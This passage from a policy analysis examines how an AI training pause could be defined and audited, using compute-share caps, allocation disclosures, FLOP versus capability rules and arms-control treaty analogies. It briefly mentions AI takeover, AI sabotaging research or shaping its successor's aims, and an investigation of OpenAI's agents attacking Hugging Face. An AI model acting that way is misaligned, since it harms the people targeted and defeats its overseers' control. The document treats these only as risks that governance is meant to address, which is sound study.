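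Inspectors could also measure the electric current flowing into each chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a monitor that compared the current with a reference recording of declared work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing prohibited training. But if the reference recording is corrupted, the monitor can fail without raising an alarm. The method also seems unable to settle the question about reinforcement learning, because a chip generating practice attempts is running ordinary inference.

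### Limits that leave some room for research

Lifland and colleagues' longer-term option would require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing on external inference and at least 25% on safety work whose code and outputs they publish, with limited exceptions. That would leave at most 5% for secret research, spare chips and everything else.

Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work in the 25%, not decide whether it was really about safety. A company that used this share to find better training methods would be giving them to its competitors, and outsiders could see an egregious violation for themselves. The drawback is that any useful method developed there, intentionally or not, would spread to everyone.

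A company might also not have enough customers to keep 70% of its chips busy. It would then have to cut prices, rent chips to others or switch some off, and the rule has to specify whether idle chips count in the total.

Two members of the same group proposed a maximum share in November. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, start with an example of what a company might disclose about its computing today. They then show how it might look after a large shift away from capabilities research:

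| Use of computing | Today | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities compute is the sum of the first two rows, and it falls from 66% to 20%. The figures are illustrative and don't describe a particular company.

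Dean and Larsen suggest limiting this share to 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would add a year before an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in progress once AI systems do the work of improving AI. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable arrangement. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any detail.

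A share limit might gain only about as much time as Dean and Larsen estimate, because growth in the company's total computing can offset the cut. Going from 66% to 15% cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. If total computing quadruples every year, capabilities compute returns to its original level after about 13 months. If the total doubles every year, that takes about 26 months. Dean and Larsen's estimate may rest on different assumptions, but any fixed percentage permits more research as a company buys more chips, while a developer-wide limit on total FLOP would not.

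A share limit can also permit a very large amount of computing. A company with a million H100-equivalents could use 150,000 of them for capabilities work. At 40% utilization in a 16-bit format, they would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, nearly twice the highest proposed per-run cap. The company could use all of that computing to train one model. Drafters who want to prevent this would also need to cap the computing used in each training run.

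A limit on the share of computing used to improve AI has an advantage over a per-run cap because it also counts small experiments. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that pacing works much better if it slows the discovery of new methods, because delaying training runs alone builds up an overhang.

### Accounting for the chips

All these limits depend on regular, externally audited reports of how a company uses its computing. Lifland calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures, and Dean and Larsen describe how a company would produce one.

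The company first logs every job, recording the GPU-hours it used (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the company also records who is responsible, which code and data the job uses, and whether an AI agent started it. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens and the account that made the request. It also keeps the text, unless it has agreed not to retain the customer's data. If customers' requests are used in training, the company has to log that too.

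Next, the company converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio can decide whether the company complies. Suppose it serves customers with 92,000 H100s and does research on 8,000 newer chips. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes 14.8% of the total. If each counts as 2.5, research takes 17.9%, which exceeds a 15% cap. Companies would publish the ratios they used, but a binding rule should set the same ratios for everyone. Because the log records how long the chips ran and not how many operations they performed, no one has to estimate utilization, which complicates every FLOP count.

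The company then classifies each job as capabilities or non-capabilities work, partly with AI and partly by hand, and estimates how much computing was idle. Idle computing includes chips that are broken, kept as spares, or in new racks not yet in use. Chips wrongly reported as idle could be running any job, so this estimate needs as much checking as the job log.

Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the resulting shares, its methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. It also describes around 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a fraction f of the computing in that pool really went to capabilities work, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrongly classified project is:

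1 − (1 − f)³⁰

The sample has a 96% chance of including a miscategorised job if a tenth of the computing is in the wrong category, but only a 45% chance if a fiftieth is. Repeated reports would improve the odds. Readers would still have to recognise the mistake from the company's own description, and the sample can't include jobs the company never logged.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports in documents where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later moving to financial disclosures or filings under a dedicated law. Directors who might be liable for a false figure would have a reason to check it themselves. This wouldn't stop executives who are willing to lie or staff who deceive them.

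### What counts as a capabilities activity

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as computing that improves AI capabilities at all, even if it also makes AI safer. The main examples are training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, and running models inside the company to help with any of these.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, explain what such a definition has to achieve:

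- Cutting the computing spent on capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- It should still do so if companies change or relabel their work to avoid the category.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would pass all three tests. Westover and Sheffield propose a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their computing to improve safety and to give outsiders access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their exempt categories include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If auditors found either category too hard to judge, the drafters could drop that exemption and count the work as capabilities.

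In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work under the cap than leave out work that speeds up AI. They also think it doesn't matter how the rule classifies activities that use very little computing, which is reasonable for an accounting rule because small jobs barely change the percentages. But researchers could have developed many of the training methods in Barnett's catalogue, described in the previous section, with almost no computation. A company could comply with the cap and still find methods like those.

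Suppose a company runs a programming assistant for customers and later trains on some of the conversations. Dean and Larsen count the computing behind those conversations as capabilities compute, although it also served customers. If the company in the table, after its shift, decided to train on conversations that had used another 5% of its computing, its capabilities share would rise from 20% to 25%. The company might make that decision months after publishing its report, so the rule would need either to require a correction to the old report or to count the computing in the period when training begins. Otherwise, a company could store conversations as ordinary customer service and train on them later, and the computing that produced them would never count against its allowance.

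Suppose researchers train a model to admit when it hasn't finished a task. This is safety work, but the model probably also becomes a better programmer, because it stops building on its own mistakes. Dean and Larsen's wording makes this training a capabilities activity, and Westover and Sheffield's preference for including doubtful work supports the same classification. A program that only detects false reports, and that nobody uses in training, is more likely to qualify for the narrow safety exemption. The rule would therefore make some of the most practical safety research compete with ordinary model development for the same 15%, and a company in a hurry might cut the safety research first.

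Some product work can also advance AI capabilities. Teaching a model one law firm's document format looks like narrow product development. Software that halves the cost of running a model is different, even if engineers wrote it to make a product cheaper, because the company can also use it to generate twice as many practice attempts for reinforcement learning on the same chips. If the rule is meant to err on the side of including too much, tests of that software should count as capabilities work. Customers would then wait longer for cheaper AI, which is a real drawback but probably an acceptable one for a pause.

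### Delaying the use of new models for research

As an alternative to the minimum shares, Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months before. A model completed on 1 January could serve customers at once but couldn't work on its successor until 1 October. The delay would slow progress and postpone the day when an AI can sabotage research or shape the next model to share its aims.

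This rule permits training runs of any size but makes researchers wait nine months before using a new model. Its effect grows as progress speeds up, because the newest model they may use is then further behind the newest one that exists. The rule would slow a company much less while people still do most of the research.

The drafters also have to define when a model finishes training, because developers update their models often. If every update restarts the nine months, a company has to freeze a copy and do without later improvements, including safety fixes. If the nine months start at the end of pretraining, a company could give an old model a large amount of new reinforcement learning and use it for research the next day.

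Checking the date is easy, but Lifland explains that checking the use requires nearly the same accounting as a share limit. Auditors have to confirm that no internal job runs a restricted model, and that staff aren't bringing in results from the version sold to customers or from another company's new model. The links between jobs in Dean and Larsen's log would help with an agent that writes training code, since they show which agent started which experiment. They wouldn't cover a researcher who uses a personal account to ask a restricted model for ideas.

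### How accurate the audit could be

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that further measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6% despite that incentive.

The 6% figure is a forecast for an audit system that its designers have only just proposed. Achieving it would be impressive, because the European Commission accepts estimates of training computation that are off by up to 30%, and those come from developers with much less reason to mislead.

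If the 6% error is a share of all the company's computing, how much it matters depends on the limit. Under a 15% cap, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. In the earlier example, where total computing quadruples every year, capabilities compute would then return to its original level after about 10 months instead of 13. The cap could still slow development despite that error. If the error is 6% of the capabilities figure itself, the true share would be about 16%, and the error would hardly matter.

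The same 6% error would defeat an inference-only pause. In a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000, which could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is enough to train a model well above SB 53's threshold while the company reports no training. A complete halt to training is easier to define than a 15% cap, but it requires a far more accurate audit.

Dean and Larsen worry most about computing missing from the company's own records and capabilities work recorded in the wrong category, and note that both can happen without deliberate deception. For example, a manager whose team is short of chips has an incentive to believe that a borderline project is about safety. Leicht finds limits on inputs such as computing easy to measure and agree to, but "fairly easy to game".

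Auditors would also depend on AI to read the logs, which has had mixed results so far. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so METR used AI to analyse them, which cost roughly $400,000. METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI, the company under investigation, for permission to process more text per minute, and it finished with doubts about whether the AI's findings were reliable.

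A company could afford a much larger audit than METR's in every reporting period, since two weeks of computing on a million H100s costs about $670 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Making the audit reliable is harder. If the AI that sorts the jobs tends to accept plausible but false labels, it will make that mistake throughout the log, and auditors who check its work with a similar model may not notice. They would need people to classify a random sample of jobs independently, and to test the AI on mislabelled jobs whose true purpose they already know.

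## Input rules and capability standards compared on one developer's year

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content legislators fix in advance, from standards, whose content a court decides after the fact. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Similarly, a FLOP cap is a rule, while a ban on AI that could destroy humanity is a standard. A capability limit tied to a published test falls in between, because its drafters fix the content in advance but developers learn whether a model is legal only after training it.

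Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. The cost of writing comes once and the cost of applying comes with every case, so a rule is cheaper when there are enough cases:

n > R ÷ (s − r)

Here n is the number of cases, R is the extra cost of writing the rule, and s and r are the costs of judging one case under the standard and under the rule. Suppose governments spend $50 million more to negotiate a FLOP cap than a one-sentence ban, checking a FLOP count costs $50,000, and judging a model's capabilities costs $1 million. The cap becomes cheaper overall at the 53rd training run, which a single large developer could reach in a year or two.

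Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. Engineers can calculate a run's FLOP before it starts, but they can't find out then how a panel of experts will judge the model. However, a developer who knows exactly where the line is can train right up to it, or move work into whatever the rule leaves out. That is harder under a standard, although the developer can still hide a model's abilities or argue about what the standard means.

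Rules also produce errors that their drafters could have predicted. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP forbids a harmless translation model that takes 2 × 10²⁴ and allows a dangerous one that takes 8 × 10²³. A judge applying a standard could get both cases right, given good enough evidence. But in ordinary law a court can award damages after an accident, whereas a late judgement about a catastrophic model may be useless, which is a good reason to accept a fairly crude rule.

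### Limits in kilotons and tons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised that to 150 before the Soviets could answer, because the defence secretary insisted on it. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 appealed mainly because it interfered least with the American weapons programme. Governments negotiating a FLOP cap would be similarly tempted to set it just above the training compute of their own companies' next models.

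The limit also took effect almost two years after the signing. In the meantime the United States tested warheads and bombs with roughly two to seven times the permitted yield and collected the data it needed for its next generation of weapons. AI developers with two years' notice of a pause would presumably finish their largest pretraining runs before it began.

The long dispute that followed was about how to measure an explosion's yield. Analysts estimated yield from the strength of the seismic waves, using a formula based on American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same yield. The Americans had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

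In 1977 a US scientific panel accepted that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) called the claims of cheating incorrect and blamed them on a failure to account properly for geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as real, and *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, said remote seismic methods weren't accurate enough to verify the limit.

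Random error made the dispute worse. American officials said seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some told Congress that the Soviets might therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. Because the Soviets couldn't control the direction of a random error, the test was just as likely to measure over 600.

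The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which a shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. When the two countries tried it together in Nevada in 1988, CORRTEX measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty. The treaty tolerated one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with leading to ratification in December 1990, 16 years after the signing.

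FLOP counts can have both kinds of error. If American inspectors assume that Chinese chips reach the same utilization as H100s, all their estimates could be wrong in the same direction, as the Nevada formula's were. They could correct this by timing a known workload on the Chinese chips. For random error, van der Vink and Paine give a formula for combining independent methods:

F = K^(1/√Z)

K is the uncertainty factor of each method, Z is the number of methods, and F is the uncertainty factor of the combination. Three seismic methods, each accurate to a factor of 2, give a combined factor of about 1.5. Two FLOP estimates, each accurate to a factor of 1.3, would give about 1.2. The formula applies only if the estimates are independent.

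The 150-kiloton limit also mattered less over time, because missiles became more accurate and engineers got better at predicting large yields from small tests. A fixed FLOP cap similarly weakens as training methods improve.

A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same 150-kiloton limit to explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals, and limited groups of explosions set off together to 1,500 kilotons in total. Because the 150-kiloton limit covered both uses, a country couldn't test a larger weapon by calling the test an excavation. Drafters of an AI pause could similarly apply one FLOP cap to commercial, academic and safety work, but this would lose the benefits of exempting safety research.

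The naval powers faced similar problems in 1922. Their treaty, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each, so they had to agree on how to weigh a ship. They counted the crew, ammunition and stores, but not fuel or reserve boiler water. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, notes that no ship was ever loaded that way but calls the definition a useful compromise because it made the limit fairer between navies. Countries still cheated extensively, and the site considers Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst case.

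According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, the powers limited each cruiser, destroyer and submarine to 10,000 tons but didn't limit how many a country could build. This is like a per-run cap with no cumulative cap. For aircraft carriers they set both kinds of limit, generally 27,000 tons for each ship and 135,000 tons in total for the United States.

Treaties can also ban weapons by purpose. Scher and colleagues cite a protocol that forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. They note that it isn't meant to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. That may be enough for a battlefield weapon, but a pause has to prevent the dangerous model from existing.

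### Compute as a filter or as a prohibition

In 2024 Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, questioned whether training computation is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler, replying the same year, agreed that computation is an imperfect proxy but thought Hooker had misunderstood what the thresholds were for. They wanted regulators to use computation as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Such a filter has to work early and cheaply, which rules out capability tests. Flagging some models by mistake is acceptable, because a developer can drop a precaution once tests show that the model doesn't need it.

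*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny "rather than an end in and of itself", but one of its examples supports Hooker's case. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If the jumps are real, nobody can be sure that the next dangerous ability will appear only above a given threshold.

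Heim and Koessler's reply doesn't support a pause based on FLOP. They wrote that computation alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take, and a FLOP prohibition uses it that way. Scher and colleagues have to argue instead that a cap set too high could be catastrophic, while one set too low would only be expensive. That argument is sound if the danger is as large as they believe, and much weaker otherwise.

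Since 2024, legislators have mostly used computation as Heim and Koessler recommended, to decide who must report rather than what to forbid. Hooker's warning about obsolescence has also held up well. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining looks dated now that Cursor reports using more computation to further train Composer 2 than was used to train its base model. The 2026 proposals to limit loss or shares of computing are partly attempts to find a measure that stays useful longer.

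### Combining a cap with tests

A pause can use both computation and capability tests, and how it combines them determines which runs it stops. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty can stop a run that either exceeds the FLOP cap or shows worrying capabilities. A pause that used Heim and Koessler's filter would stop only large runs whose models then failed capability tests.

Suppose developers propose 100 runs, of which 10 are dangerous. A FLOP cap alone would stop 8 of the dangerous runs and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, while tests alone would stop 7 and 9. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the combinations work out as follows:

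| Design | Dangerous runs stopped, out of 10 | Harmless runs stopped, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP cap alone | 8 | 18 |
| Capability tests alone | 7 | 9 |
| Stop a run that fails either | 9.4 | 25.2 |
| Stop only a run that fails both | 5.6 | 1.8 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Someone who fears catastrophe should want the stricter combination, and someone who mainly fears needless bans should want the looser one. The stricter combination would probably help less than the table shows, because the two checks' mistakes aren't independent. A new training method can make a small model dangerous in a way that testers haven't learned to look for, and such a model would pass both checks.

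Input rules and capability standards require much of the same verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into confirming how a developer produced a model, checking that the model has the required properties, accounting for all use of known data centres, and looking for hidden ones. Enforcing a FLOP cap already requires all of these except checking the model's properties. According to the paper, whistleblower programmes and interviews are usable with relatively little preparation, but countries will probably be able to get around the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. The paper also describes the risk that a country could verifiably comply with a FLOP or test-score limit that doesn't address the danger.

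Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as caps fall, the search for hidden clusters will fail before the tracking of new chips does, because even a secret chip factory would be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

The draft treaty also combines a rule for what is forbidden with a standard for when the pause ends. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after alignment researchers have built a years-long record of solving problems in their field and experts have reached a consensus on which methods work. They leave the details open, so the United States and China could agree on every FLOP count and still disagree for years about whether to resume training.

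### The developer's year

A developer begins the pause with a checkpoint that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It has a trillion parameters and a loss of 0.76 on a shared test. Over the next year the developer does four things:

- It gives the checkpoint 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of continued pretraining, using established methods.
- It runs forty experiments of 5 × 10²³ FLOP each, without saying what they are for or which models they start from.
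- It trains a new model of 30 billion parameters from scratch with 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The model performs as well as the best one available a year earlier, though not as well as the checkpoint.
- It serves customers, and doesn't train on their conversations.

The developer owns 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization in a 16-bit format, all the training would take them about 12 days, leaving the rest of the year for customers. The table gives a separate verdict for each activity, assuming that the existing checkpoint is legal to use.

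| Definition | Continued pretraining | Forty experiments | New small model | Customer service | Measurement that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only new training | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | FLOP in each run, and where each run ends |
| Per-run cap of 10²⁷ FLOP | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | FLOP in the largest run |
| Per-run cap that starts at 10²⁴ and falls 2.8-fold over the year | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | FLOP and date of each run |
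| Lineage cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Starting checkpoint of each run |
| Project cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Which model each experiment helped |
| Developer-wide cap of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year | Allowed alone | Allowed alone | Allowed alone | Allowed | Total training FLOP for the year |
| Draft treaty's training limits | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Starting checkpoints, and whether the methods are on the approved list |
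| One-third rule for old models, 10²⁴ for new ones | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | FLOP used to train the original checkpoint |
| Cap of 100 billion parameters | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Parameters in each model trained |
| Cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s per cluster | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Number of chips and the links between them |
| Ban on research into better training methods | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Purpose of the experiments and novelty of the methods |
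| Dangerous capability limit | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Thorough tests of each finished model |
| No system better than the developer's best at the start | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear | The same tests on old and new systems |
| Loss limit of 0.70 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Loss of each base model on the shared test |
| External inference only | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Purpose of every job on every chip |
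| At most 15% of computing for capabilities | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Audited chip-hours by purpose |
| Nine-month wait before using new models for research | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Which AI models helped, and when they finished training |

### The update to the old checkpoint

Seven definitions forbid the continued pretraining, seven allow it, and three leave it unclear. The definitions differ mostly because some compare the update with a fixed cap and others compare it with the checkpoint's original training, to which the update adds only 4%.

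If the developer only wants to add recent news and medical research, the low caps wrongly block an update that would barely improve the model's abilities, and customers are left with an outdated model. The one-third rule and the 10²⁷ cap allow that update, but they would also let the developer spend the same FLOP on programming data and get a much better research assistant. The FLOP count is the same in both cases, so inspectors would have to look at the data or test the result to distinguish them.

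The loss limit of 0.70 allows the update because the usual scaling formula predicts that loss will fall only from 0.76 to about 0.756. A pause that froze loss at its starting level would forbid the update. The predicted fall is barely larger than the standard error of 0.003 on a test of 250,000 tokens, though comparing both versions on the same text would cancel some of the error.

### The forty experiments

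The experiments together use the same amount of computation as the update, yet a per-run cap of 10²⁴ allows all of them. Allowing them is a serious mistake if the developer is looking for better training methods, because those methods would weaken the cap for everyone who learned of them. It may be the right result if the experiments test ways to make models more honest.

Capability tests probably wouldn't distinguish these cases, because both sets of experiments could produce forty unimpressive models. A research ban addresses the difference directly, but inspectors would have to judge what the researchers were trying to learn. Under a project cap, whether the developer complies depends on how it groups the work. Three experiments for one model break the cap because they use 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, but all forty are allowed if each is for a separate model.

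A record of each experiment's starting checkpoint would settle several unclear verdicts. An experiment breaks the lineage cap if it starts from the old checkpoint, but not if it starts from random parameters. An experiment on the old checkpoint would also reach five times the draft treaty's limit for further training of existing models.

The developer-wide cap limits total compute better. Under it, the company could do the update or all of the experiments, but not both. If it did the update and the small model, it could run only 18 experiments before reaching 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so keeping its product current would mean giving up more than half of its research.

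### The new small model

The low per-run cap's treatment of the small model is its most worrying result, because it allows a new model as good as last year's best while forbidding a 4% update. If last year's best took 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer has matched it with 1/125 of the compute. That is near the top of the range Scher considers plausible for one year of catch-up progress, and it may have involved distillation.

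Only the inference-only rule clearly forbids the model. A dangerous capability limit would also forbid it if last year's best model was over the limit. In that case, every definition that allows it has failed. The model's file is 60 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so it would fit on one H100 and be easy to copy or steal.

If last year's best model was harmless, another model of the same ability adds little danger by itself. The method used to train it is the bigger concern, because it may produce a much more capable model in a larger run. The injunction sought in California, which compares new systems with the company's existing best, would allow this model because it isn't more capable. The draft treaty's approved list of methods is more useful, since inspectors could refuse the run for using an unfamiliar technique, though they might also refuse a harmless model with an unusual design.

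Under a falling cap, whether a run was legal would depend on when it took place. If the cap fell steadily by a factor of 2.8 a year, a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP would be legal until about 20 March and one of 5 × 10²³ FLOP until early September. Developers would rush to finish their largest runs early in the year.

### Customer service and company size

Nearly every definition allows the developer to serve customers. A cap on cluster speed would nonetheless cause the most trouble for this activity, which a pause has the least reason to restrict. The developer could do all the year's training in about four months on one legal cluster of 10,000 H100s. But it would have to divide its other 90,000 chips among separate clusters, and inspectors would have to decide whether clusters serving the same customers counted as one.

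Whether the same training breaks the 15% limit depends on the company's size. The year's training takes about 29 million H100-hours, which is 3.3% of this developer's capacity but 16% of the capacity of a company with 20,000 H100s. Tying the limit to size makes sense if the aim is to make every company shift its priorities, but not if the aim is to stop a particular kind of model from being built.

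A low compute cap, with approval and capability tests required for runs below it, would avoid several of these mistakes. Inspectors could refuse the small model's training method before the run and test the model as it developed. But 100,000 H100s could finish the run in under six hours, and careful tests take days or weeks. On 1,000 H100s the run would take about 23 days, which leaves time for at least a few checks. A pause that relies on tests during training must therefore limit the number of chips a run may use as well as its FLOP.
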